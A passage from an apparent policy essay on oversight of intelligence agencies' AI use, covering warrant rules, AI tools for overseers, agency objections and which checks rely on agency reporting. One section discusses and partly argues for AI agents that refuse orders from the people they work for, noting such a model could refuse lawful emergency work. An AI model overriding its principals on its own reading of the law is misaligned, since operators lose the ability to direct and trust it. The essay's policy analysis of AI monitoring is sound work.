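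A warrant requirement would let someone outside the agency decide whether it can search. In November more than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked Congress to require a warrant for reading Americans' communications. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argued that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyze Americans' data. Thomas Massie's H.R. 8470 would require probable cause before federal law enforcement accessed Americans' private digital data (Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*). Because that rule would apply to access, officials would find it harder to argue that a filter or an AI summary is not a search. But the bill covers law enforcement, so it might not apply to the NSA and the CIA.

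Officials object that warrants would take too long and that investigators often lack probable cause early in a case. The objection about delay is weaker than it sounds for the searches the FBI logs. It logged 7,413 in 2025, which would be fewer than three per working day for each of the FISC's eleven judges. The objection about probable cause is stronger, since an agent who wants to warn the target of a foreign hack may have no evidence that the person did anything wrong. Many warrant proposals therefore make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent.

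### AI tools for the overseers

A committee with a dozen specialists can't read millions of log entries, but software can. An overseer's own AI could find cases where an agent had copied the same justification hundreds of times, or choose which cases a person should read. Inspectors general have already done something similar with pandemic relief. Investigators matched loan applications against Social Security records, and in 2023 reported $5.4 billion in loans linked to more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers.

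METR and Redwood Research used AI agents to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and those agents made mistakes. An overseer would be safer using a model from a different supplier than the agency uses, and should have people check a random sample of what the model marks as harmless. Title VII, the AI part of S. 4615, would give the committees no such tools, though the Senate committee encouraged the CIA to use AI for declassification.

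### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

All these proposals help someone discover a violation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, proposes preventing some violations by training AI agents to refuse to commit them. The agents would obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if the people they worked for ordered otherwise. The article calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and treats their use by governments as a particular concern. It suggests that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights, and could require agents to be law-following before a government uses them in high-stakes roles.

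Training AI agents to refuse unlawful orders is the most direct answer to abuse, because it would replace part of the check that is lost when an operation needs fewer people. The hardest question is who decides what the law means. Government lawyers approved waterboarding in 2002, and a model trained to accept their opinions would have allowed it. A model that relied on its own reading could refuse a lawful operation in an emergency, and an enemy might learn to trigger refusals. Training agents to refuse only clear violations, such as spying on a president's election opponent for political gain, would avoid much of this problem but leave the disputed cases to people.

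No intelligence agency has publicly tried using AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives suppliers a reason to train their systems not to refuse. NSPM-11 does not require systems to refuse such orders. Overseers would also learn little from refusals unless the software sent a record of each one to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general.

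### The agencies' objections

Intelligence officials usually warn that more overseers mean more leaks, and there is some evidence for this. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unreleased committee report, and in 2018 the committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. But the largest known leaks came from people working for the agencies or the military, such as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira. A few more cleared overseers would add little to the number of people who can already see secrets, though an overseer with access to many agencies could do more damage than most of those people.

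Delay is a fair objection to approvals and warrants, but a much weaker one to logging, which software does while an agent works, and to random inspections, which happen afterward. FBI witnesses have described colleagues skipping searches because of the paperwork, but nobody has published a measure of how many threats this caused the bureau to miss.

Officials also argue that rivals such as China will not slow down for inspectors. Rick Crawford, the House committee's chairman, said his bill had a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race." A slower agency could lose an advantage, and public reports might reveal what American systems can do. But the reports on novel uses would be classified, and British inspectors already examine their agencies' AI, with no published evidence that the inspections have held the agencies back.

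### Which proposals depend on the agency's word?

Reports on novel uses, Schiff's report, incident notices and the register all depend on what an agency knows and chooses to write down. They could still expose a risky plan or give a committee a starting point for questions. Warrants partly depend on the agency too, because a judge learns only what the application contains. Officials must also first recognize that they need a warrant, and the FBI's filter shows how they can fail to do so.

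Human approval and law-following AI would restrain a system even if no one had described it accurately, but overseers would have to test these restraints to know whether they worked. Technologists and AI tools are only as independent as the records they get, so an expert who reads a summary written by the agency is still relying on the agency.

Direct access and independent testing depend least on what the agency tells its overseers. Inspectors could search the network for AI systems missing from the register, and testers could run the model the agency actually uses. Overseers would still need a complete copy of that model, and logs that neither the agency's staff nor its AI agents could change.
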